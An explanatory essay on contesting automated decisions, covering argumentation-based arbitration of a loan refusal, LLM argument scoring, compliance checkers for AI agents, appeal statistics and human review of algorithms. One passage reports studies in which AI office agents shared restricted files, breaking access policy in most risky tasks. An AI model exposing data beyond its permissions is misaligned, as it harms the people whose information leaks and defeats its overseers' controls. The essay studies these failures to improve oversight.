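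The dialogues that van Berkel and Straßer study begin with a question of the form "Why this, despite that?" This is more demanding than a bare "why?", which is easy to answer badly. For example, a driver might ask why she may overtake on the left despite her duty to drive on the right. A successful answer has to defend the permission against every objection and defeat the argument for the duty. Similarly, an applicant who asks "Why did you refuse me, although I have been a good customer for years?" would make the bank address her best point immediately.

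As the two sides add arguments, the decision alternates between supported and unsupported. The dialogue ends when the side that is behind can't find an argument strong enough to reverse that status. If that side is the bank, the appeal succeeds.

The possible dialogues about a decision form a tree. The decision is the root, each branch is one dialogue, and the end of each branch can specify the resulting obligations and permissions. If the applicant for a youth loan cannot rebut the evidence of her identity card, her branch might end with permission for the bank to refuse. If she proves that the date is wrong, it might end with an obligation to correct the record and consider her application. Dignum and colleagues do not explain how a successful appeal creates such obligations, leaving that to future work.

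A program can arbitrate only if the institution fixes a strict list of the arguments and evidence it will accept. Dignum and colleagues give examples such as complaints that a bank chose the wrong norm or counted an applicant's adult children as dependants. If the bank left complaints about norms off its list, applicants could not challenge its choice of norms through this process. Dignum and colleagues therefore suggest that the list itself could be open to contest and audit.

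### A refused loan, move by move

Ioannou and Michael (2024), in *An Automated Arbitrator for Contesting Dialogues*, built a prototype around one invented dispute, in which a bank has refused a loan to a woman with two children. The bank has an outdated credit score for her, and she knows the correct one.

The prototype uses Prudens, a programming language for rules with priorities. Each argument has a number, and when two arguments conflict, the one with the higher number wins, however small the gap. Suppositions all have the number 0, so two opposed suppositions cancel out. Associations have numbers from 11 to 19, and perceptions from 21 to 28.

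After each move, the arbitrator works out what follows from all the arguments so far. It upholds the refusal if they imply that the bank should refuse, and overturns it if they imply the opposite. If they imply neither, the bank has to support its decision with a new argument. If the bank can't, the arbitrator overturns the refusal.

In the table, an arrow means "implies". The three verdicts in bold come from Ioannou and Michael, and the rest are derived from their rules and numbers.

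| Move | Arguments added, with priorities | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| N01, bank | Refuse (0) | Upheld |
| N02, applicant | Don't refuse (0) | Needs support |
| N03, bank | High care-giving obligations (0); low credit score (0); both → refuse (11) | **Upheld** |
| N04, applicant | Long-held account (21); frequent transactions (22); both → good customer (12); good customer → don't refuse (13) | **Dismissed** |
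| N05, bank | Low balance for over a year (23); low balance → not a good customer (14) | Upheld |
| N06, applicant | Credit score not low (0) | Needs support |
| N07, bank | Score is 582 (27); 582 → low (15) | Upheld |
| N08, applicant | Score is 590 (28) | **Needs support** |
| N09, bank | 590 → below 600 (16); below 600 → low (17) | Upheld |
| N10, applicant | Care-giving obligations not high (0) | Needs support |
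| N11, bank | Female (24); two children (25); female → "female obligations" (18); two children and female obligations → high care-giving obligations (19) | Upheld |
| N12, applicant | No female obligations (26) | Needs support |

At N03 the bank assumes that her obligations are high and her score is low. She hasn't disputed either claim yet, so the bank's rule applies and the refusal stands. At N04 she introduces a rule that the bank should not refuse good customers. Her rule has priority 13 and the bank's has 11, so the arbitrator dismisses the refusal. At N05 the bank argues that she isn't a good customer, rather than attacking her rule. Its rule about low balances (priority 14) beats her rule about long-held, busy accounts (priority 12).

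N08 is a dispute about a fact. Her score of 590 (28) defeats the bank's 582 (27), so the rule that a score of 582 is low no longer applies. That leaves the bank's supposition that her score is low and her supposition that it isn't. These cancel out, so the refusal needs support again. She succeeds only briefly, because 590 is also below the bank's limit of 600.

Ioannou and Michael give no verdict after N12, but it follows from their rules:

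1. Her objection (26) defeats the rule that women have "female obligations" (18).
2. The rule that combines those obligations with two children (19) therefore doesn't apply. The bank's claim that her care-giving obligations are high is a mere supposition again, and her supposition from N10 cancels it.
3. The bank's rule from N03 needs both high obligations and a low score, so it doesn't apply either.
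4. Her own rule about good customers can't help her, because the bank's argument from N05 still stands.
5. Only the opening suppositions are left, one for refusing and one against, and they cancel out.

The arguments imply neither outcome. Since the dialogue ends there, the bank has failed to support its decision and the refusal falls.

This result is weaker for her than the one after N04, when the arguments implied that the bank should not refuse her. After N12, they only fail to show that it should. In the tree of Dignum and colleagues, the N04 result could oblige the bank to lend, and the N12 result could oblige it to decide again without the reason that failed.

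If the bank had a rule that anyone with two children has high care-giving obligations, whatever their gender, it could reply with that rule and the refusal would stand again. She would then have to argue that the bank may not count care-giving at all, which she never does in the dialogue. The arbitrator tests only what somebody disputes. If she had given up after N11, it would have upheld a refusal that depended on her gender. A checker that compared each of the bank's rules with the policy could find that problem even if she never raised it.

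### Who decides which argument is stronger

Ioannou and Michael assume that there is a true ranking of conflicting arguments in each case and that the arbitrator knows it. The applicant and the bank may not. The list of priority numbers looks arbitrary, but most of the rankings follow from the type of argument, because any perception beats any association and any association beats any supposition. Only three are open choices:

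- The rule in favour of good customers (13) outranks the rule about care-giving and credit scores (11).
- The rule about low balances (14) outranks the rule about long-held, busy accounts (12).
- The score of 590 (28) outranks the score of 582 (27).

These choices can change the course of the dispute. If the first ranking were reversed, the refusal would survive N04. If only the second were reversed, the applicant would still be a good customer after N05, and the arbitrator would still dismiss the refusal before anyone mentioned gender.

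In the third ranking, the arbitrator prefers 590 because the inventors of the case know that the bank's figure is out of date. In a real dispute, the two sides would disagree about whether it was, and somebody would have to check a dated report from the credit bureau. Ioannou and Michael acknowledge that they do not address how an arbitrator can tell whether a perception is justified.

It is also odd to assume that the arbitrator knows every possible argument, every ranking, and what each side believes, because it could then work out the strongest case for each side without a dialogue. In practice, the dialogue would be useful because the arbitrator doesn't know all this, and the applicant can supply facts missing from the bank's files. But without that knowledge, the arbitrator is no longer guaranteed to rank the arguments correctly.

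If the bank can set the priorities after a complaint arrives, it can decide who wins. Writing them into the compliance contract beforehand would be fairer, and would let a regulator examine them along with the norms. Publishing them would also help applicants, because someone who knows that a low balance outweighs a long history with the bank won't base her appeal on that history.

However, none of the three rankings affects whether the refusal survives N12. By then the refusal depends on the claim that her care-giving obligations are high, and the only real support for that claim is the rule about her gender. The arbitrator has entered her objection to that rule as a perception, which automatically beats any association.

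### A norm entered as a fact

At N12, the applicant objects that gender should not be used to determine care-giving obligations. This is a norm about how the bank may reason, but the prototype translates it into a perceived fact about her, that she has no "female obligations". She might look after both children full-time and still be right that the bank may not infer this from her being a woman.

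The outcome of the dispute depends on how the arbitrator translates her objection. If the arbitrator entered it as a supposition, with priority 0, it would lose to the bank's rule, which has priority 18, and the refusal would stand. If it were entered as an association, she would win only if its priority were above 18, and somebody would have to justify that ranking, perhaps by pointing out that discrimination law overrides a bank's own rules. If it were entered as a perception, she would win without any justification. But the bank could likewise claim to perceive that she does have such obligations, and the arbitrator would then have to rank two "facts" that are really opinions about what the bank may do.

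Van Berkel and Straßer offer a better model. In their system, an argument can conclude that a norm does not apply, and it then attacks every argument that relies on that norm. In their example, Billie ought to help her neighbours. If she goes, she ought to tell them she is coming, and if she doesn't go, she ought not to tell them. Billie stays at home, so her duty to help can no longer serve as a reason for anything else. This defeats every argument that she should tell the neighbours she is coming because she ought to go.

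For the loan, the corresponding argument would be that a prohibition on discrimination makes the bank's gender rule inapplicable. This rightly leaves the applicant's actual circumstances undecided, because the bank might have proper evidence about them. The argument would also apply to the next woman refused on the same ground, whereas a "fact" about one applicant helps only her. The method would need adapting, because Billie's norms concern what she ought to do, while the bank's rule concerns how to classify a customer. Somebody would also have to add the prohibition to the system beforehand.

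### The need for complete rules

Algocate, a system by Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer, closely resembles the arbitrator. Their paper, *A Framework to Contest and Justify Algorithmic Decisions*, also treats contesting and justifying as parts of one process, with norms as the standard. Freiesleben and colleagues object that this approach needs complete rules and a ranking of arguments. The same objection applies to Ioannou and Michael, although their example suggests that the ranking may be the smaller burden, since only three choices were open in a dialogue of twelve moves.

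Completeness is harder to achieve because the prototype contains a fixed set of statements. A translation table links each sentence of the invented dialogue to its formal version. Ioannou and Michael also had ChatGPT 4o match differently worded sentences to the nearest entry, and they report high consistency but give no figures. An applicant can therefore express a listed argument in her own words, but she can't make a new one. If she said that her mother looks after the children, the table would have no entry for it, and the nearest match might be something she didn't mean. Ioannou and Michael name letting speakers make their own arguments as a next step.

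Gaps in the policy are less dangerous for applicants because unsupported decisions are overturned. If nobody has written a rule that would justify a refusal, the bank loses. But if the missing rule is an exception in the applicant's favour, she loses, because nothing counters the bank's general rule.

A dialogue also depends on what the two sides choose to reveal. Freiesleben and colleagues observe that decision-makers often have little incentive to give people evidence those people could use against them. The prototype doesn't test whether care-giving obligations influenced the bank's model or whether the bank's representative thought of them afterwards. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, a survey from November 2026, warns that strategic exchanges require models of deceptive dialogue as well as a method for combining arguments.

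### The case for argumentation

Despite these difficulties, Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues consider argumentation ideally suited to contesting automated decisions (*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, 2024). They think a contestable system needs a way to explain itself, grounds for the challenge, a means of redress, and interaction between the two sides. Researchers have already used argumentation for each of these separately. It can represent how a model reaches a result, structure a conversation about that result, and revise a set of rules when an objection succeeds.

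One example is a model that lends only to people in continuous employment, which it defines as having a job and no career breaks. It refuses an applicant who has a job but took parental leave. If the bank tells her only that career breaks counted against her, she can explain why she took one. If she can see the rule that treats any break as a lack of continuous employment, she can object to the rule itself because it penalises parents. The bank could then provide redress by adding an exception for parental leave.

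Leofante and colleagues ask for more than Dignum and colleagues, whose approach can handle a dispute without examining the model's internal workings. Leofante and colleagues accept this when someone contests only the result, but they argue that challenging the reasoning requires an explanation that reveals it. They also want a successful challenge to change the system. They leave aside disputes that are only about input data, though a wrong entry is the only problem for many applicants, because correcting the data doesn't require changing the model.

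They wrote a position paper, and they say that evidence for the claim is still to come. Combining the separate techniques into a complete system would take a lot of engineering, including writing programs that can handle very large sets of arguments.

### Language models that supply the arguments

Language models could reduce the need to write every argument in advance. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024), a model writes arguments for and against a claim and gives each a score between 0 and 1. A fixed formula then combines the scores. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which the model generates arguments and a formal program determines which are acceptable.

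In the formula, several supporters with strengths *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on have a combined strength of

*s* = 1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)…

The attackers' combined strength, *a*, comes from the same calculation. If the claim starts with a score of *v*, its final score is

If an argument has a starting score *v*, and its supporters and attackers have combined strengths *s* and *a*, its final strength is *v* + (1 − *v*)(*s* − *a*) when the supporters are at least as strong as the attackers, and *v* − *v*(*a* − *s*) when the attackers are stronger.

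The system accepts a claim if its final score is above 0.5. In one example, the claim is that Spain once banned the works of the astronomer Johannes Kepler. The model writes a supporting argument with a score of 0.85 and an attacking argument with a score of 0.70, and the claim's final score is 0.75. The formula gives that final score if the claim's starting score is about 0.7.

Freedman and colleagues compared four versions of their method with three ordinary ways of prompting a model on general, common-sense and medical questions. Accuracy was comparable, but their method lets a person see the arguments behind an answer, change a score or add an argument, and get a new result from the same formula. An ordinary model is not guaranteed to respond as intended when someone disputes its answer in conversation.

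The arguments faithfully explain how the answer was calculated, because the answer depends on nothing else. They don't explain why the model wrote those arguments or chose those scores. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the guarantees depend on the arguments being accurate and complete.

Adding up scores is also a doubtful way to apply a policy. Suppose the claim that a bank may refuse an applicant starts at 0.7, and its supporting arguments have a combined strength of 0.95. The applicant shows that the refusal depended on her gender, which the law forbids absolutely, so her argument gets the maximum score of 1. The claim's final score is 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.665, and the system still accepts the refusal. Weak arguments can also accumulate, so that five supporters at 0.2 each have a combined strength of 0.67 and outweigh a single attacker at 0.6.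 This may be reasonable when weighing evidence about Kepler, but a prohibition should defeat any number of business reasons. Unlike this formula, the priorities in the loan dialogue can ensure that.

*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) turns the method into a web application. Users can adjust scores with a slider, add supporting and attacking arguments, and upload documents for the model to draw on. The application is a demonstration for one user at a time and one yes-or-no question, and the paper includes no evaluation of it. A contest between an applicant and a bank would need at least two users, who would probably want to change the same scores in opposite directions.

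### Changing the answer for everyone

In both of these systems, a correction affects only the case at hand. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) presents ArgEval, a system in which a correction can also affect later cases. A language model reads policy documents, lists the possible decisions, and writes general arguments for and against each. Each argument has a formal condition for when it applies. For a particular case, the model extracts the relevant facts, the program removes arguments whose conditions aren't met, and the formula scores the rest.

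ArgEval was tested on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, using four clinical guidelines as the policy. The 360 patients were invented and covered every combination of a few values for age, sex, general fitness, tumour location and one genetic marker. An oncologist helped write the rules that determined the correct answers for nine treatments. The table shows how often each method's scores matched those answers when using each of two small models from 2025.

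| Method | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| The model scores each treatment directly | 87.8% | 86.3% |
| The model writes new arguments for each patient (4 versions) | 84.3–86.8% | 82.2–86.2% |
| ArgEval's general arguments (8 versions) | 44.3–84.9% | 62.8–88.2% |

The best version of ArgEval was slightly more accurate than anything else, but the worst was very inaccurate. A mistake in a general argument affects every patient it applies to, so the details of the set-up matter a great deal. Every version of ArgEval produced less than half as much text as direct scoring, so it took much less computation to run.

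Dejl and colleagues then contested the recommendations for a single patient, using a version that matched 80.1 per cent of the answers. This version had ranked an intensive course of radiotherapy and surgery too highly. They slightly changed the scores of the arguments about radiotherapy and clarified two definitions so that the model would identify surgery as unsuitable for a tumour in the thalamus. These changes corrected the patient's recommendations and raised the match across all patients to 87.8 per cent, or about 250 more correct answers out of 3,240.

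That is an impressive improvement from one complaint, but the test made it easier to achieve. A third of the invented patients had a tumour in the thalamus, so one clarification could help up to 120 of them. Real loan applicants would have less in common. The measure was also lenient. A score from 0.5 to 1 counted as correct for a recommended treatment, 0.25 to 0.75 for a possible one, and 0 to 0.5 for an unsuitable one. Taken literally, a system that always answered 0.5 would match every label. Dejl and colleagues also measured how well each method ranked the treatments, and that improved too. After the contest, the system did about as well as the same model did when it scored treatments directly.

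The victims of robo-debt needed a change that applied to everyone, but individual victories at the tribunal left the system as it was. Such a change also raises a question of authority that the experiment didn't face, because the researchers knew the right answers and nobody opposed them. An applicant who persuades a bank to give less weight to low balances may help people with a similar history but harm others whose applications depended on the old scores. Before adopting the change, the bank could rerun past applications with the new arguments and examine the ones whose results differ.

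## Checking after a complaint or before the decision takes effect

In post hoc review, someone checks a decision after the organisation has made it, usually because the person affected contests it. In the invented loan dispute, the arbitrator acted only after the applicant objected. If she had accepted the refusal, nobody would have noticed that the bank's case depended on her gender. The alternative is in-loop approval, in which a program or person checks each decision before it takes effect.

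In their closing discussion, Dignum and colleagues say that one framework can either test a decision afterwards or form part of a feedback loop and "verify and approve each decision made", which they compare to keeping a human in the loop. They offer no experiment to support this claim.

### One policy at two moments

The claim is plausible for the part of the framework that compares a decision with a policy. A program that applies the retirement rule will give the same result whether it runs a second before the refusal goes out or three months later. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) comes close to testing this. It describes a policy written in three forms: as a program that runs while an AI agent works, as a version that an outside auditor can run on stored records, and as a specification in formal logic. The program and the auditor's version agreed on all 720 test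 records, though both could contain the same misreading of the policy.

If the check happens before the decision takes effect, the bank still has the right model and data, so nobody needs to replay the decision. If a missing fact leaves the verdict undetermined, the bank can ask for that fact while the outcome can still change.

But some norms can't be checked in advance. The bank's refusal of Carla in March breaks the equal-treatment norm only if the bank later approves somebody like her. An in-loop checker can confirm only that the bank has not broken the norm so far.

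An approval can also go out of date. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an insurance agent program that may approve payouts below $5,000 without asking senior staff. It approves a claim for $4,800. Before the insurer pays, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200, which requires senior approval. The first approval was valid, but a payment that relied on it would break the policy. The checker therefore has to run again just before payment.

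Before a decision takes effect, the dialogue is much harder to run than the policy check, because nobody has objected yet. A program could produce arguments for the applicant, but only from the information in her file.

### Logging, holding and blocking

If a checker finds a breach before the decision takes effect, the organisation can log the breach, hold the decision for a person to review, or block the decision automatically.

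Logging lets the decision go ahead without delay, and the bank can count its breaches, including those nobody complained about. But the 52-year-old still receives her refusal, and the log helps her only if somebody reads it and corrects the decision.

In some American states, after a caseworker calculates a household's food benefit, an experienced colleague checks the case for mistakes before the state pays. States don't have enough staff to check every case fully, so they have to choose which ones to check fully. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) considers a language model that would read each file and the written policy, then flag specific discrepancies for the reviewer, such as wages that don't match a pay stub.

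An automated checker can block an action without a reviewer. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes an office assistant that is asked to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the three files has a harmless-sounding name, "Team Reference Sheet", but contains guidance on pay that only managers and human resources staff may see. The paper's checker, Sentinel, first tries the action on a copy of the company's records and tests the result against seven rules. It can then allow the action, block it or ask for clarification, and in this case it blocks the action.

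Blocking works well when doing nothing is safe, as it is for the engineer, who can wait for the folder. But if a checker blocks the refusal of a loan, the applicant has neither a loan nor an answer. The checker could instead approve the loan only if the policy determined the right decision, as the norm about payments below 30 per cent of income does.

Holding a decision for review also harms some people more than others. If the Australian government had held its robo-debt notices, the recipients would have lost nothing by waiting, but a family waiting for food benefits may go hungry. This is a good reason to hold decisions that take something away from people more readily than decisions that give them something.

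### The argument from cost

In their 2020 paper, Aler Tubella and colleagues doubted that checking every decision would usually be worth the money. The system would have to work out whether a norm applied and how to act on it, and might have to look up facts about the outside world that it would not otherwise need. They thought an organisation that was willing to pay could check every decision, or only critical ones. Otherwise, it might be cheaper to check only contested decisions and "bear the cost of sanctions instead" when one turned out to break the rules.

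Suppose a bank makes 100,000 decisions a year and 3 per cent of them, or 3,000, breach its policy. If people contest 10 per cent of those breaches, the bank examines 300 and the other 2,700 stand. The bank also examines any complaints about decisions that complied with the policy.

Now suppose the bank runs every decision through a checker that catches 90 per cent of breaches and wrongly flags 5 per cent of compliant decisions. It finds 2,700 breaches, nine times as many. It also flags 4,850 of the 97,000 compliant decisions, for a total of 7,550 flags. The checker judges about 95 per cent of decisions correctly, but only 36 per cent of the decisions it flags are real breaches.

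If the bank only logs the flags, all 2,700 breaches still take effect. If it blocks every flagged decision, it also blocks 4,850 permissible ones. If it holds them for review, someone has to read 7,550 files.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on whose costs count. Suppose each breach revealed by a complaint costs the bank $500 in compensation and staff time. The 300 complaints then cost it $150,000 a year, so even a perfect checker would save it money only if checking cost less than $1.50 a decision. This calculation leaves out whatever the other 2,700 people lost, because they didn't complain. If the bank had to pay $500 for each of the 3,000 breaches, a perfect checker would be worth up to $15 a decision. The 2020 argument is therefore sound advice for an organisation that pays only when someone complains, but it doesn't show that checking only contested decisions is best for the people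 affected.

Relying on complaints also misses most breaches in the applicant's favour, because people rarely contest them. If the bank approves a loan that an applicant can't afford under the policy, she is unlikely to object, even though she may later default. Suppose 1,000 of the 3,000 breaches are of this kind. If 10 per cent of the other 2,000 lead to a complaint, the bank finds only 200 breaches.

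The US federal government has auditors examine a random sample of food benefit cases, and counts both overpayments and underpayments as errors. From October 2027, states whose errors amount to 6 per cent or more of their payments will have to pay part of the benefits themselves, which could cost some of them over a billion dollars a year. This gives states a strong reason to find mistakes that no household would report.

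Chohlas-Wood used past audit data to simulate how states and districts might get below the 6 per cent limit. One method ranks cases by a statistical estimate of their risk and leaves the reviewer to find what is wrong. Another uses a language model to flag particular discrepancies. Of the 27 states and districts that started at or above the limit, risk scores alone could bring 25 below it, AI flags alone 19, and the two together 26. Where risk scores alone and the combination could both succeed, risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much. In nearly every case, the reviews cost far less than the penalty.

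The simulation assumed that a language model would flag 80 per cent of the errors visible in a file and that 80 per cent of its flags would be correct, but did not test a model on real files. It also assumed that a reviewer would need five minutes to check a flag but ten to search one part of a file, and would be more likely to correct a flagged error. Much of the sevenfold saving follows from these assumptions, although the combination remained cheaper in most places when Chohlas-Wood varied them.

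At five minutes each, the bank's 7,550 flags would take about 630 hours to review, compared with over 8,300 hours for all 100,000 decisions. If the norms are in code, the computing would cost far less than collecting the facts and reviewing the flags. According to *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), a coded check takes microseconds, while a language model that judges compliance takes seconds and costs money for every word it processes. A program could apply the retirement rule to all 100,000 loans in about a second.

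### Checkers that read a written policy

Code can't apply every norm. *Not Self-Decidable* gives two examples from rules on disclosing conflicts of interest. Code can calculate whether a disclosure went out within three days, but deciding whether a conflict is "material" requires judgment. A program that only looked for a mention of a conflict would pass every disclosure that contained one. In 2020, an organisation would have needed a person to judge materiality, but it can now ask a language model that reads the policy for each check.

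One example is gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that anyone can download and run. They check whether a piece of content complies with a written policy, which an operator can change without retraining the model. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model scored 46.3 per cent on an internal test, slightly more than the much larger GPT-5 at 43.2 per cent. The test gave the model several policies at once and counted its answer as correct only if it was right about all of them, so a checker that was right 86 per cent of the time about each of five unrelated policies would score only 47 per cent.

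OpenAI acknowledges that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still outperform the gpt-oss-safeguard models. The models are also too slow and need too much computing power to run easily on everything that a large platform carries. According to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers to choose what a similar internal model should check. It sometimes runs this slower check in the background and intervenes later, which falls between in-loop approval and post hoc review. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reported that safety reasoning had still used up to 16 per cent of OpenAI's total computing power in some recent launches.

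Errors are a bigger problem than speed when checking loan decisions, because a bank has far fewer decisions to check than a large platform has messages. In *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025), large models were over 88 per cent accurate at judging compliance and took 200 to 360 milliseconds per case. Smaller models were faster but only 61 to 69 per cent accurate. Even at 360 milliseconds per case, a large model could check 100,000 decisions one at a time in ten hours.

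*AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared checkers that decide whether an AI agent's actions broke a policy of up to 100 rules. It used 1,000 examples from its own AdaptiveSafety set and 543 from DynaBench, a test that *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) introduced for an earlier checker. About half the examples in each were violations. The table gives the results for the largest AdaGuard model and for GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025. The false-flag rates are calculated from the published precision and recall. The last two columns apply each result to the invented bank, where only 3 per cent of decisions are breaches.

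| Checker | Test | Breaches caught | Compliant cases flagged | Flags at the bank | Flags that are real breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard-8B | AdaptiveSafety | 82.2% | 3.2% | About 5,600 | 44% |
| AdaGuard-8B | DynaBench | 74.9% | 21.4% | About 23,000 | 10% |
| GPT-5.2 | AdaptiveSafety | 93.8% | 41.6% | About 43,200 | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | DynaBench | 74.9% | 9.1% | About 11,000 | 20% |

None of these matches the invented checker, which caught 90 per cent of violations and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of compliant decisions. AdaGuard came closest on AdaptiveSafety, where 96 per cent of its flags were correct. At the bank that share would fall to 44 per cent, because compliant decisions are much more common there and produce more false alarms.

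AdaGuard also did much better on its makers' own test. Hoover and colleagues' larger model did better on theirs too, with 80.1 per cent accuracy on DynaBench but only 64.1 per cent on AdaptiveSafety. A bank therefore needs to test a checker on its own policy rather than rely on a published score. Feng and colleagues also recommend this, and advise keeping human review for consequential decisions. GPT-5.2 is a year old, and newer models would probably do better, as they did when translating tax forms.

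The wording of the policy also matters. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a checker that looks for confidential data in prompts people send to AI coding tools. With a detailed policy for this narrow task, it was 96.8 per cent accurate and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of harmless prompts, typically taking about 0.7 seconds. With a one-line policy, accuracy fell to 64.6 per cent, so an organisation that uses a language model still has to work out what its rules mean.

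Models are also poor at checking conditions that have to match exactly. *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (2026) tested six models on checking requests to unlock something. Two let through more than 40 per cent of the unauthorised requests, while another rejected 40 per cent of the legitimate ones. The models tended to accept records that merely resembled the authorisation the policy required. A bank would be safer if it used code to check dates, amounts and permissions, and used a model only for words like "material" or "reasonable". People would have to decide which conditions go to code, because *Not Self-Decidable* finds that models do this badly, with some sending too much to code and others too little.

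A better model also can't make up for a missing fact. Wu and Gong gave five models office tasks in which the documents didn't show who was allowed to see them. The models broke the policy in 54 to 59 of the 60 risky tasks. A checker that looked only at the content of each action was right 68.8 per cent of the time. Sentinel, which could also look up who was allowed to see what in records Wu and Gong had created for the test, was right 93 per cent of the time. In a real company, those facts may be scattered across several systems, and some may be out of date.

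The checker's own verdict may also be hard to check. *SOCpilot* (2026) points out that a language model used as a judge adds a second layer of decisions that can vary from one run to the next, while fixed rules produce the same list of violations every time. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard can display reasoning that contains invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy it has to apply. A bank that used such a model to approve its loan decisions would have two opaque systems instead of one, and an applicant might need to contest both.

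Cheap checkers have therefore weakened the 2020 argument but not refuted it. Once the facts are available, checking every decision against a clear rule now costs almost nothing. For norms that need judgment, most of the cost comes from sorting real breaches from false alarms.

### How many people appeal

The invented example assumed that people contest 10 per cent of breaches. Nobody can measure the real figure without knowing which decisions were wrong, but American health insurance offers some evidence of how often people challenge refusals in general. American insurers often require approval before they will pay for a treatment. They use AI to review some requests, but the published figures do not separate these decisions from those made by human staff.

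*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, covers private insurers in Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for older Americans. These insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million requests for prior approval in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the denials, and the insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of those they reconsidered, or about 380,000.

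The share of all denials that were mistakes is probably below 80 per cent, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal and, as KFF notes, some requests may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later. Still, if just 10 per cent of the denials that nobody appealed were wrong, that would be about 360,000 more mistakes, almost as many as were corrected on appeal.

Other insurance markets have very different figures. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers bills for treatment already given to people who buy their own insurance on a federal website. Insurers denied about 85 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks. Customers appealed fewer than 1 per cent of these denials, and the insurers upheld 66 per cent of those they reconsidered. Many people may not know what they can do. In a 2023 survey, only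 40 per cent of consumers thought they had a right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51 per cent were unsure.

Who hears the appeal may also matter. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) compares how the largest insurers handled ordinary requests for approval in 2025.

| Insurance market | Requests denied | Appealed denials reversed |
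|---|---|---|
| Medicare, private insurers | 12% | 67% |
| Medicaid, private insurers (for people on low incomes) | 14% | 47% |
| Federal marketplace | 18% | 43% |

In Medicare, if a private insurer upholds its own denial on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The other two markets have no automatic outside review. Government inspectors have suggested, according to KFF, that the automatic review makes Medicare's insurers reconsider more carefully. The explanation is reasonable, but the markets differ in many other ways, and rates among the Medicare insurers ranged from 40 per cent to over 90.

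These figures support checking decisions before they take effect, because so few people appeal. Appeals also matter, because many people who do appeal get a different answer. A checker that saw only the original request might have upheld many of the same denials, particularly if a missing document arrived only with the appeal.

### How well people review decisions

If the bank holds flagged decisions, the result depends on the people who review them. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that most research shows people can't reliably catch an algorithm's errors and biases. Green thinks policies requiring human oversight can therefore do harm by creating a false sense of security and letting the vendors and officials responsible for an algorithm avoid blame.

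*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises a later experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions supposedly from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent.

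The effort needed to correct an error also affects whether people correct it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they already had a favourable view of AI. A loan officer who can approve a refusal with one click, but must write a report to overturn it, has a similar incentive to let a wrong refusal stand.

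People don't always defer to algorithms. Judges frequently override algorithmic recommendations, according to the research review *Man and machine* (2026). In one laboratory study, people who received an algorithm's advice made better predictions than people without it, but still did worse than the algorithm alone. Some judges, though, outperform the algorithm. A bank therefore can't evaluate its reviewers by how often they disagree with the system. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends also examining the reasons reviewers give, the time they spend and whether they have real authority to change a decision.

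Courts are a good example of in-loop checking by people, because a court must approve a judgment even against someone who never responds. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studies Los Angeles cases brought by companies that buy old debts. Only 6 per cent of defendants in the court's debt cases respond. If a defendant doesn't, the company can ask for a default judgment, and court staff spend about four minutes checking that the request meets more than a dozen requirements.

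The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. In 4 per cent, a major defect, such as a debt that was too old, should have prevented judgment. In 10 per cent, inconsistencies should have reduced the amount awarded. A random sample of 92 requests included 6 with major defects, and the court had rejected none of those 6. The court applied an external policy to every case before the decision took effect, but still missed these breaches.

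Worledge and colleagues then gave similar cases to 66 law students. Half worked alone, and half had an AI assistant that gave a recommendation on each requirement and quoted the relevant passages from the file.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with a major defect that students rejected | 8 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| Cases with too high an amount that students caught | 11 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
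| Cases without a major defect that students wrongly rejected | 18% | 9% |

The students with AI were also about 26 per cent faster on a typical requirement. They sometimes accepted bad advice on points that unaided students got right, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes. There were few defective cases, so the difference between 8 and 9 means little. The clearest improvements came on tasks such as finding a date or a balance in a long file, where a quotation is quick to verify.

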